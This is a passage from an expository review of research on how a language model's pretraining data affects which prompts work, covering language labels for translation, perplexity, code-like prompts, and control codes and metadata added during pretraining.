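| Label for the target language | High: found | High: chrF | Medium: found | Medium: chrF | Low: found | Low: chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English name ("French:") | 1,207 | 52.8 | 219 | 30.6 | 38 | 28.3 |
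| Code ("FR:") | 506 | 56.7 | 62 | 17.2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Native name ("Français:") | 781 | 60.8 | 136 | 46.1 | 64 | 42.3 |
| Word for "translation" ("Traduction:") | 831 | 59.1 | 352 | 44.6 | 122 | 38.1 |

The results for language codes closely match the counts. Codes worked better than English names for the four high-resource languages, where they were fairly common, but very poorly for the 29 low-resource languages, where the researchers found none. PaLM did much better at translating into the low-resource languages when given the other labels, so the code itself must have been the problem.

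The counts are much worse at predicting which label will do best within a group. English names were the most common label for high-resource languages but scored lowest. This is less surprising because the likelihood ratio also depends on a label's other uses, and "French:" can come before many things in an English text, such as an English comment about the language. Briakou and colleagues counted only labels before translations, so their figures aren't enough to calculate the full ratio.

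Results for some languages also suggest that a label's other uses matter. PaLM's training data contained plenty of Indonesian, but replacing "Indonesian:" with the code "ID:" cut the score from 58.9 to 12.2, and only 3.3% of the outputs were in Indonesian. This is probably because "ID:" usually introduces an identification number. The code for Chinese, "ZH:", has few other common uses, and it raised the score from 20.3 to 24.8 even though the search had found no translations labeled with it.

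Ordinary words also had an advantage that the counts don't capture. The researchers found neither the English name nor the code for Telugu, a language of southern India, before any translation. PaLM still wrote in Telugu 84.2% of the time when given the English name, scoring 34.9, but never did when given the code, scoring 1.3. It had presumably learned what "Telugu" means from other text, and had learned from other languages that a name followed by a colon can introduce a translation. It could then combine the two, as the argument from training data predicts for familiar words.

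However, all of these prompts were short labels. Briakou and colleagues didn't test a full sentence such as "Translate this into French", so their results support using familiar words and layouts but don't show that sentences work better than labels. For French and German, even two-letter codes that no developer had trained the model to obey worked better than the English names.

### What the labels changed

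The labels mainly affected which language PaLM wrote in. A separate program checked the language of each output:

| Label, English into all 44 languages | chrF | Outputs in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| English name | 31.1 | 69.1% |
| Code | 11.2 | 18.8% |
| Native name | 45.0 | 97.2% |
| Word for "translation" | 41.6 | 83.5% |

A rough calculation suggests that PaLM scored lower with the English name than with the native name almost entirely because it wrote in the wrong language more often. If outputs in the wrong language scored zero, those in the right language would average 31.1 ÷ 0.691 = 45.0 with the English name and 45.0 ÷ 0.972 = 46.3 with the native name. The true gap between these averages is somewhat larger, because a wrong-language output can earn a few points for shared letters. But PaLM seems to have translated about equally well with both names when it wrote in the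 right language.

This suggests another reason native names worked so well. "Français" is a French word, and French words are usually followed by more French, whether or not the text is a translation. Native names beat English names in 43 of the 44 languages, including many for which the researchers had found no examples of the native name preceding a translation. The exception was Indonesian, where using the native name lowered the score from 58.9 to 27.3.

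The choice of label made little difference for translation into English. Average scores ranged from 31.0 to 33.0 BLEU, with the English name scoring highest. English made up about 84% of the natural-language data in the researchers' later experiments, which copied PaLM's mixture of languages. The prior in the formula was therefore already high, and PaLM was likely to write in English whatever the label.

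Adding five worked examples to the prompt removed the gap between English and native names. Both scored 50.3, with 99.9% of outputs in the right language. The examples showed which language to write in, so the label no longer had to.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) derives a mathematical version of this result. Under certain assumptions, including that examples from different tasks are distinguishable, the effect of a prompt's template on the output is at most

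$$2\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \text{a term that depends on pretraining},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. If each example halves the first term, five examples leave about 3% of it. The result covers five of the six prompt formats in the paper. The second term doesn't shrink as the user adds examples, so they can't make up for everything that is missing from pretraining.

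### Removing the translations

Counting labels in the training data and testing them as prompts shows only a correlation between how common a label is and how well it works. To test for cause, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on data with and without the translations, which made up only about 0.5% of the data. They replaced the translations they removed with other bilingual text, so that models of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

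| High-resource languages into English (BLEU) | With translations | Without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, no examples | 12.5 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 billion weights, five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 8 billion weights, no examples | 24.0 | 22.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion weights, five examples | 30.4 | 27.4 | 3.0 |

The 1-billion-weight model lost more than half its score without examples. The larger model lost much less, perhaps because it could learn more from only loosely bilingual text. Even an 8-billion-weight model trained almost entirely on English scored 17.3 when translating from high-resource languages into English. The researchers suggest that it learned from the small amount of non-English text their filters missed, and from similarities between languages that share the Latin alphabet.

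These results are good evidence that accidental translations in the data caused part of the models' ability to translate, but weaker evidence that the data explains which prompts work. Removing a translation removes both any label in front of it and information about what foreign words mean, and a model without that information will translate badly whatever the prompt. To isolate the effect of the labels, a researcher would have to keep the translations and change only the text before them.

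### Perplexity as a substitute for counting

Counting how often a prompt appears in the training data rarely works for longer prompts, so Gonen and colleagues used perplexity. For each of nine tasks, they wrote a few prompts by hand, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, then translated the results into other languages and back. They tested the resulting 94 to 178 prompts per task on three sizes of OPT and on Bloom, an open multilingual model with 176 billion weights.

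Small changes in wording had large effects on accuracy. When the largest OPT model sorted news stories by topic, it was right 40.9% of the time with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The next table gives the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy. A negative number means that prompts with lower perplexity, which are more familiar to the model, tended to be more accurate.

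| Task | OPT, 175 billion weights | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions in tweets | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Correct grammar | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Twelve of the fourteen correlations are negative, so more familiar prompts do seem to work better, but the strength of the relationship varies widely. Perplexity accounts for 59% of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation) in the strongest result, and 9% where the correlation is −0.30. The other two tasks, naming a word's opposite and translating single words, gave more consistent results. For word translation with the largest OPT model, the correlation between perplexity and the log probability of the right answer was between −0.44 and −0.48 in all nine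 languages tested.

Choosing prompts by familiarity therefore helps on average, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy. The three most familiar prompts beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 points with Bloom, but on AG News they lowered Bloom's accuracy from 63.5% to 51.0%.

Comparing the two models also counts against a simple link between a prompt's familiarity and its success. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten most familiar prompts for a classification task, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate.

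Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, tested a different kind of prompt on Chinese reviews. Their models fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. The researchers put a short template before each review and had the model choose between two words for the blank, such as "very pleased" and "not pleased". These are the results for reviews from online shops, where guessing would be right half the time:

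| Template | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| [very/not] pleased | 14.1 | 73.1% |
| [extremely/less] pleased | 16.9 | 67.5% |
| [very/not] good | 18.5 | 55.7% |
| [yellow/green] black | 28.6 | 50.5% |

Accuracy falls as perplexity rises, but the last template is a poor test of familiarity because "yellow black" is both an unusual phrase and unrelated to whether a customer liked a product. Even a model that had seen it many times would have no basis for connecting "yellow" with praise. On restaurant delivery reviews, the less familiar of the top two templates was instead slightly more accurate (69.7% to 67.8%).

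Lu and colleagues then used perplexity to choose among larger sets of templates. This beat random choice in 15 of 16 tests with handwritten templates, but in only 11 of 16 with program-generated ones. Perplexity also tended to favor longer texts, so the researchers used only reviews of 14 or 15 words for the comparison in the table.

### Where familiarity is not enough

Familiarity predicts much less when the tasks differ in difficulty. *FAMICOM* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested three open models with up to 13 billion weights on questions from 28 multiple-choice tasks. The researchers put worked examples from other tasks before each question, which gave about 100,000 combinations. They measured familiarity by how closely related a prompt's key words are inside the model, because this predicted success better than perplexity did.

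Familiarity alone had a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy. The researchers then estimated each question's complexity by asking the model how many steps it would take to solve. Dividing familiarity by complexity raised the correlation to 0.85. In one example, the model must pick the film most like four others. The wording is ordinary, but the model has to work out what the four films have in common and then compare each option with them.

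The jump from 0.43 to 0.85 is weak evidence about wording, though, because complexity varies mostly between questions. When Li and colleagues chose between prompts for the same task, choosing by the combined measure improved average accuracy by 4.6 points over the original prompts, while choosing by perplexity improved it by 3.3. Familiarity is thus more useful for choosing between two wordings of the same request than for predicting whether a model can carry it out.

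### Why correlation does not settle the cause

A familiar prompt can do well for reasons other than its familiarity. In word translation, for example, Gonen and colleagues found that prompts with quotation marks, such as 'The word for "dog" in French is "', had lower perplexity and better results than prompts without them. But an opening quotation mark also makes it obvious that a single word should come next, which would help even if the rest of the prompt were unusual. The correlations of perplexity with performance weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38 among the prompts with quotation marks, and were weaker still among those without them.

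An effect of difficulty can also look like an effect of frequency. *Adam's Law*, by Lu and colleagues, found that newer models also do better with common words than rare ones. GPT-4o mini solved 68.7% of math problems in common words and 60.7% in rare ones, and Llama 3.3 solved 88.8% and 80.5%. However, the researchers produced the two versions by asking for "more common, simpler words" and "less common, more complex words", so complexity changed along with frequency. They also estimated frequency by averaging the frequencies of individual words in outside sources, which ignores word order and may not match the models' training data.

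*Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) tested five models on software-requirements tasks and found that the features of wording most consistently linked to worse results were strings of compound nouns, many characters per token, and many conjunctions. Vocabulary variety hardly mattered. A prompt full of long compound nouns may be rare in the training data, but it is also hard to read, and we can't tell from a correlation which of these explains the worse results.

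Better access to training data doesn't solve this problem on its own. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) searched about 81.7 trillion tokens of web text for phrases typical of three ways to prompt a model on math: reasoning step by step, writing code, and setting up equations first. Equation language was abundant, which fits the success of equation-first prompts, but the paper describes this evidence as correlational. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) studied the content of answers and found that Pythia models produced better-matched pairs of phrases in translation when those pairs were more frequent in pretraining. That could explain why a model can produce a translation, but not why one request for it works and another fails.

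### Changing the data instead

Researchers can better test whether the training data is the cause by pretraining several models on slightly different data. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) did this in *Just Go Parallel* with models of 1.1 billion weights. They copied the layout of the accidental translations in PaLM's data, which gives the name of a language, a colon and a sentence, then the same for its translation. In one version of the data, they put each sentence next to its translation. In another, they shuffled the English sentences, which kept the same text but broke up the pairs.

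| Translation without examples (BLEU) | Pairs together | Pairs broken up |
|---|---|---|
| English to Indonesian | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Indonesian to English | 27.5 | 14.7 |
| English to Chinese | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Chinese to English | 7.4 | 4.5 |

Both models read the same sentences for the same length of time, so the difference comes from which sentences were placed next to each other. This strongly supports the first step of the argument from training data, that a model learns what tends to follow a given context. Even with five examples in the prompt, the second model scored only 3.3 from English into Indonesian, compared with 31.8 for the first. Qorib and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

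In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's ability to translate depends on bilingual documents in its training data. They trained models with 1.35 billion weights on English and either German, Spanish or French. Removing all bilingual documents, about 2% of the data, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the documents that contain translations, about one in seven of those removed, raised the score to 20.2. Putting back the much larger set of documents that mix languages without translating raised it only to 12.4.

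The models trained without translations often failed to attempt the task. When Shao and colleagues asked for German, the share of outputs in German fell from 86.6% to 43.6%, and most of the rest repeated the English, even though every prompt contained five worked examples. In PaLM, five examples had been enough to make up for a poor label, but PaLM's training data contained millions of translations. Examples seem to help a model find a task it has already learned, and to help much less when pretraining contained little of the task.

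The outputs that were in German were also worse, scoring 7.7 compared with 17.4. A caption in the paper gives 18.5 and 25.1 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the drop in quality is uncertain. The missing documents therefore affected both whether the model followed the prompt and the quality of its output when it did.

In both experiments, whether a model could respond to a request for a translation depended on less than 3% of the training data. This supports the idea that training data explains which prompts work, but not that the amount of prose does. Shao and colleagues removed and restored ordinary web text, and most of it made little difference. But neither experiment compared different labels for the same translations. A direct test would be to pretrain one model with "FR:" before every French translation and another with "Translate into French", then try both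 prompts on both models.

Prose may not be the most useful kind of training text for teaching a model to learn from examples in a prompt. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, small parts of a model that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. The researchers estimated how much each piece of training text had contributed to these heads in small Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, then retrained the models with the most influential pieces either removed or repeated.

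Removing up to 10% of the text in this way delayed the induction heads, and repeating it made them appear sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen text had almost no effect. The models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt rose and fell along with the heads, which suggests that the same text was responsible for both. The most influential pieces all contained repetition, and included XML, LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents), program code, database rows, and a meaningless string of repeated letters.

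Whichever training text Chen and colleagues removed or repeated, the models ended up with similar induction heads, and mainly differed in how quickly they formed them. It is also unclear how much these heads matter for a bare instruction, which contains no earlier pattern to continue.

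## Do models trained on much computer code respond better to code-like prompts?

The argument from training data predicts that more computer code in training should help code-like prompts more than it helps prose. For a model whose training data has a share $m$ of code, the quantity to watch is the gap between its two scores on the same task:

$$G(m) = S_{\text{code-like}}(m) - S_{\text{prose}}(m).$$

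If training on code makes models respond better to code-like prompts, then $G$, the gap in performance between code-like and natural-language prompts, should rise with $m$, the amount of code in the training data. A high score with a code-like prompt isn't enough to show this, since the model may be good at the task with either prompt, or the code-like prompt may contain more information. In some pairs of models, the one trained on more code shows a larger gap, but the models differ in much besides their data. A comparison of OpenAI models on 12 tasks found no consistent shift in the gap.

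### How much of the training text is still prose?

Prose still makes up most of the data in the main stage of pretraining for open models. *SwaFlow* (2026) breaks down Dolma 3 Mix, the training data for Olmo 3, and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives figures for two other open models, SmolLM3 and Marin.

| Pretraining data | Web pages | Computer code |
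|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix | 76.1% | 6.9% |
| SmolLM3, first stage | 79.8% | 12.0% |
| Marin, first phase | 92.6% | 6.1% |

Dolma 3 Mix also contains 13.6% science papers in PDF form and 2.6% mathematics. Web pages, papers and encyclopedia articles make up about 90% of the mix. In SmolLM3's first training stage, code and mathematics account for 15% of the data. None of these breakdowns has a separate category for synthetic questions and answers, so they don't measure how common such text is.

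The mix of training data changes in later training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a second stage of 100 billion tokens in which web pages and science papers made up only about a third. One collection of code supplied 10.0% of the tokens, and one collection of synthetic mathematics supplied 10.7%. The description "trained mostly on prose" therefore fits the bulk of pretraining but not every stage.

Even a small share of code in the training data can be a very large amount. *SwaFlow* counted 521 billion tokens of code in Dolma 3 Mix, about 13 times as much as in PaLM's training data, where code made up 5%. That is plenty for a model to learn how to continue a Python function from its first line.

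### One request in both forms

Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, rewrote the instructions for 132 language tasks as pseudo-code, which looks like a program but doesn't have to run. Here is a request in prose:

> Decide if this review is positive or negative. Answer with one word. Review: The soup was cold.

In the style of their prompts, the same request becomes:

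```
def classify_review(review: str) -> str:
    """Decide if a review is positive or negative."""
    if sounds_positive(review):
        return "positive"
    return "negative"

>>> classify_review("The soup was cold.")
```

The program never defines `sounds_positive`, so the model has to get its meaning from the English words in the name. A pseudo-code prompt is thus quite different from a control code, and using one tests whether a familiar layout helps. The last line imitates a programmer typing a command, which is normally followed by its result, so the layout also leaves few sensible continuations.

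Mishra and colleagues tested two families of base models, Bloom and CodeGen. Bloom was trained on a mix of 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. CodeGen was trained first on general text and then on a large amount of code, ending with Python. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the scores measure overlap with the right answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Pseudo-code | Prose | Gap |
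|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 2 billion weights | 33.0 | 26.5 | 6.5 |
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 35.4 | 25.7 | 9.7 |
| Bloom, 3 billion | 27.9 | 25.0 | 2.9 |
| Bloom, 7 billion | 29.7 | 24.7 | 5.0 |

The advantage of pseudo-code over prose prompts was about twice as large in CodeGen as in Bloom, as expected if training on more code makes models respond better to code-like prompts. On tasks where the answer is a passage from a text, the larger CodeGen scored 30.3 with pseudo-code and 18.8 with prose, while the larger Bloom did better with prose, scoring 22.7 against 18.4 with pseudo-code.

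Some of pseudo-code's advantage came from extra English. Most pseudo-code prompts included comments and a description of the task in ordinary words, often a paraphrase of the original instruction. When Mishra and colleagues added this text to the prose prompts, the gap shrank from 9.7 to 7.9 points in the larger CodeGen model and from 5.0 to 3.1 in the larger Bloom model, so pseudo-code still helped CodeGen more than Bloom.

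However, these models were weak. On classification tasks, the best combination of model and prompt was right 44.3% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 50.9% of the time. At that level, a prompt can gain many points just by getting the model to produce one of the allowed answers. The model families also differ in their languages and the order of their training, so the share of code isn't the only possible cause.

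### Codex and GPT-3

*Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (Madaan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) based its method on the argument about training data. The task was to produce graphs, such as a plan showing which steps must come before which. Researchers usually flattened a graph into a list of pairs, which resembles little of the text models are trained on. Madaan and colleagues instead wrote it as a Python class and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. Shin and Van Durme, in *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code*, reasoned similarly about turning requests into formal commands. Earlier models had done better when they could write a stilted English version instead of the command itself, but a model trained on code might handle the command more easily.

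Madaan and colleagues tested both prompts on Codex and on text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. The scores below, out of 100, are for linking the steps of a plan.

| Model | Text prompt | Code prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 6.2 |
| Codex | 44.5 | 56.5 | 12.1 |

This looks like the predicted shift, but the GPT-3 figures are doubtful. Elsewhere the paper reports 48.9 for the same model with a text prompt, and the precision given there is identical to the one listed here for the code prompt, so two rows may have been mixed up. The pattern also depends on the measure. In a second task, drawing a graph that explains an argument, a code prompt raised the share of graphs supporting the correct side by 8.2 points in GPT-3 but only 5.5 in Codex.

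According to *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts* (Zhang, Dugan and colleagues, 2023), text-davinci-002 is a variant of the Codex model in the table that OpenAI made by fine-tuning it further on human demonstrations. If so, both models learned from the same code, and the amount of code in pretraining can't explain the difference between them.

Zhang, Dugan and colleagues used a better text model, the original GPT-3 (davinci), alongside the other two. They compared prose prompts with code-like ones on 12 tasks and filled each prompt with worked examples, up to 4,000 tokens. The next table gives the percentage-point gain from switching to code-like prompts on the six tasks scored by accuracy, calculated from the paper's scores.

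| Task | GPT-3 | Codex | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering two steps | +3.7 | +10.5 | +7.3 |
| Resolving an ambiguous reference | −1.3 | +10.9 | +9.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | −1.4 | −4.6 | +5.6 |
| Matching a step to a goal | −4.5 | −2.6 | −0.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | +6.3 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | +2.7 | −1.1 | +5.3 |
| Average | +0.9 | +2.3 | +4.8 |

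On average, Codex gained slightly more from code prompts than GPT-3 did, but only because of the first two rows. On both of those tasks, GPT-3 was right about half the time with either prompt, as it would be if it guessed between two options, so its scores there can't show which prompt suits it better. Across all ten tasks that GPT-3 could attempt, the difference between code and prose scores favored code more in Codex than in GPT-3 on four tasks, less on five, and equally on one. For summaries, all three models did better with prose.

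Surprisingly, the last column shows that code-like prompts helped text-davinci-002 more on these six tasks than they helped Codex, even though OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 on instructions in English. This is evidence against the idea that models simply respond best to whatever form of prompt they were tuned on. But code-like prompts don't help text-davinci-002 on every task. Its score on questions that require combining several documents fell from 49.0 to 35.0 with a code prompt.

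The difference might have been larger without the worked examples, because examples can show a model what the task is, however the prompt is worded. Mishra and colleagues used no examples and found much larger gains from code. But in *Code4Struct* (2022), which asked models to pick out the participants in an event, the advantage of code prompts over text prompts grew with more examples in both Codex and text-davinci-002.

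### What makes code-like prompts work?

Later experiments show that much of the improvement depends on combining code with English. In *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024) had models turn a problem into simple code, keep the original text as comments, and then answer in English by reading the code and comments, without running the code. The problems involved conditional rules, such as who may apply for a benefit. GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points on average over five tests, and 22.5 on the test that required the most reasoning steps. The smaller Mixtral and Mistral gained 4.2 and 2.7 points.

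The researchers then changed one part of GPT-3.5's code prompts at a time. On three sets of invented board-game puzzles, the losses were:

| Change to the code prompt | Loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the English comments | 5.2 to 16.7 |
| Replace the code with unrelated code | 7.4 to 9.8 |
| Replace variable names with "var_1" and so on | 4.0 to 6.6 |
| Rewrite the code as equally explicit English | 1.4 to 5.4 |

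The last row is the fairest test of form, because the content stays nearly the same. Code syntax helped, but less than English comments and about as much as meaningful variable names. Zhang, Dugan and colleagues likewise found that the style of code prompt that performed best on average had descriptive names and comments. Code-like prompts seem to work well partly because they contain many ordinary words.

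Puerto and colleagues also tested the pair of models that comes closest to isolating the effect of more code. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. These are the gains from a code prompt for the two 7-billion-weight chat versions:

| Test | Llama 2 | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about public policy | −8.5 | −5.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions about official rules | −21.4 | −39.7 |
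| Board-game puzzles, one step | −6.7 | +0.4 |
| Board-game puzzles, two steps | −1.6 | +4.8 |

On three of the four tests, extra training on code shifted the preference toward code prompts by 3 to 7 points. On the fourth, it shifted the preference 18 points the other way, because Code Llama often produced only a line break instead of an answer. The two models also had different instruction tuning. In the main experiments, each model wrote its own code, so a model that codes poorly would have worked from a poor prompt. In a check of ten policy questions, GPT-3.5 wrote flawless code for eight, Mixtral for six and Mistral for four, the same order as their gains.

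Recent models follow code-like instructions easily, but there is less evidence on whether they respond better to them than to plain English. *PromptMN* (Dovdon, 2026) marks the goals, constraints and outputs in a prompt with short labels that begin with a percent sign. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and other leading models followed these prompts without fine-tuning. This was a small feasibility test, and it can't show which form works better if a model follows both perfectly. In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Qwen3-14B learned algorithms better when fine-tuned on Python than on English descriptions with the same meaning. The paper suggests that this may be because the model was pretrained on code, or because English is wordier and more ambiguous.

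### Varying the share of code

Changing the training data directly avoids most of these confounds. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) pretrained models with 374 million weights on mixtures of English web text and code, five for each mixture. In one design, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced between 0% and 90% of the English with code. In the other, they kept the English at 132 billion tokens and added code until it made up half the data. They compared the models from this second design with models trained on the same total amount of text, all of it English.

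Most of the results concern how well models perform tasks. More code in training improved arithmetic, although the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code when code replaced English. More code also lowered scores on general knowledge, implied meanings, and turning active sentences into passive ones. When code replaced English, the average effect across a large set of multiple-choice tasks was not statistically significant ($p = 0.10$), but the effects varied more between tasks than chance would explain.

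One result concerns code-like output rather than code-like prompts. After fine-tuning, the models had to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas. On the harder sentences in a simplified version of this test, the trend line rises by about 15 points as the training data goes from no code to all code. The models had become better at working out which word plays which role. Petty and colleagues also checked whether code had taught the models to write well-formed expressions, but more code made almost no difference to whether the parentheses balanced.

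The experiment doesn't show whether the form of prompt that works best changes, because the multiple-choice questions were all in English. They measure $S_{\text{prose}}(m)$ but not performance on code-like prompts, which is also needed to calculate the gap. The lower scores are also ambiguous, because a model trained on less English may be worse at interpreting questions such as "How many legs do horses have?", or it may have learned less about horses.

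### The missing experiment

None of these researchers pretrained the same model on several mixtures and then tested it with both kinds of prompt. Petty and colleagues' design would need only a second set of prompts and larger models to do this, since 374 million weights are too few for reliable instruction following. Each request should be written as a sentence, as a plain label such as "task: summarize; length: short", and as pseudo-code, with the same information in all three. The models should be base models, so that instruction tuning in English can't favor one form, and they should be tested both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

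If the gap rose steadily with the share of code, that would be strong evidence that training data shapes which form of prompt works best. If both scores rose by the same amount, code would only have made the models more capable. A further version could strip the comments from the code before training. Petty and colleagues suspect that code helps with other tasks partly because programmers describe in English what each piece of a program does, and models may also learn to read code-like requests from those descriptions.

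## What happens when codes are trained into the model from the start?

Developers can also add control codes to the training data. CTRL's developers did this in 2019, and since 2023 several groups have trained models on similar text with and without codes and compared them. If the argument from training data is right, a code used throughout pretraining should steer a model well even if it looks nothing like prose.

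### Labeling every sentence good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used codes to mark the quality of a text instead of its source. They trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three kinds of output: toxic language, personal data such as names and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide.

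Their best method, conditional training, works as follows:

1. A program scores every sentence of the training text, or every line if the text is computer code. The researchers used a toxicity classifier, a detector for personal data and a style checker for Python.
2. The program puts a "good" token in front of each segment that scores well enough and a "bad" token in front of the rest. For personal data and code style, one detected violation made a segment bad.
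3. To generate text, the user starts the trained model with the good token, and the software sets the probability of the bad token to zero.

For a document with segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$ and labels $c^1, \dots, c^n$, training maximizes

$$\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n).$$

The labels are part of the sequence, so the model learns both to predict them and to write text that fits them. So before each new sentence, it can estimate how likely that sentence is to be bad.

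CTRL's training data had one domain code per sequence. Korbak and colleagues found that labeling each sentence or line worked much better than labeling larger pieces of text, probably because a toxic document can contain many harmless sentences.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of 4,096 generated texts from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. Filtering, which removes the worst documents from the training data, beat conditional training only on code style. A sentence labeled as bad is still useful in training, because a model can learn words and facts from it without learning to write such sentences after the token that marks good text.

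Conditional training did little harm to the model's other abilities on most tests. It slightly beat ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly matched it on a set of language-understanding tasks. The harm was clearest in programming, where the ordinary model did better than the model with labels on HumanEval, which checks whether generated programs work. Filtering closed the gap only when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

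Adding the labels late in training worked less well. Models trained with labels from the start produced 0.0013 personal details per character, compared with 0.0018 when the labels appeared only in the second half of training and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth. Introducing new tokens partway through also worsened the model's behavior and general ability for about the next 100 million tokens of training.

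The labels also made the models harder to attack. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts meant to draw out bad text and improve them over ten rounds. After ten rounds, the model trained with labels from the start leaked as much personal data as a model with labels added late leaked after one. But the attacks grew more effective every round, with no sign of leveling off.

The same classifiers labeled the training text and graded the output, so any kind of toxic sentence they miss would have gone undetected in both. The models were also very small, even for 2023.

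### Web addresses as codes

Scoring every sentence takes extra computation, but most web text already comes with a label, its address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. Pretraining with information about each document in front of its text is called metadata conditioning. The model gets the address as context but isn't trained to predict it.

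A model trained only on text with addresses does badly when a user leaves the address out. Gao and colleagues therefore removed the addresses for the last 10% of training, which they called the cooldown. They named the method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". The next table gives results for models with 1.6 billion weights, tested without an address in the prompt.

| Training text | Tokens | Average score on ten tests |
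|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Ordinary | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90% of the text, mixed with ordinary text | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| Addresses, then cooldown (MeCo) | 160 billion | 56.7 |

A model trained with MeCo matched an ordinary model while using 33% less training text. That figure depends on a difference of one point, and the researchers trained each model only once, though they also saw gains with other model sizes and other collections of web text.

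Users could still steer the model with addresses after the cooldown. On a test of common-sense questions, MeCo scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses worked too, as they had with CTRL. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each of the ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, which raised MeCo's average score by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by 0.1.

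Starting from en.wikipedia.org also made MeCo's output several times less toxic than starting without an address. Some of this reduction comes from the change of genre, since encyclopedia articles contain few insults. The address also made the ordinary model's output less toxic, but by a smaller amount. That model had never seen addresses used as labels, so it must have learned what tends to follow "wikipedia" from ordinary web text, much as GPT-2 learned what follows "TL;DR:".

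### Meaning and grouping

Gao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the addresses mattered by replacing each one with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", using the same string for every document from the same site. The resulting model scored 56.7, the same as with readable addresses. Replacing the addresses with topics of two or three words, written by another language model, gave 56.6. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2.

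A random string contains no information about a site by itself, but it shows which documents belong together. That seems to be enough to help the model learn.

This result shows how well the model learned, not how well a user could steer it, because the average scores come from tests with no address in the prompt. A user who knew a site's random string could probably use it to request text in that site's style. But inventing a new random string would not help, whereas "factquizmaster" is made of words that appeared in the training data, both in other addresses and in ordinary text. Meaning should therefore matter most for labels that never occurred in training, which is also where natural language had its clearest advantage in the direct comparisons.

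### Labels that steer but don't speed up training

A label that helps a model learn may be different from one that helps a user steer it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They labelled the pages with full web addresses for one model, quality scores for another, and a topic and format for a third, such as "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article". For each model, 90% of the documents had a label.

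Training with addresses helped the model learn, but models trained with quality scores or topics did no better than the ordinary one. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 over nine tests, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. It reached the ordinary model's final score after only 60 billion training tokens. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same (46.9 and 46.7).

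Fan and colleagues also trained a MeCo model, but it scored 46.7, the same as the ordinary model. They used different data and tests, which may be why. Both groups found that models can need less training data when addresses are included, but the size of the saving and the value of a cooldown remain uncertain.

Topic labels were more useful for steering, especially when the researchers amplified their effect. The software calculates the probability of each next token twice, with the label $c$ and without it, and combines the results:

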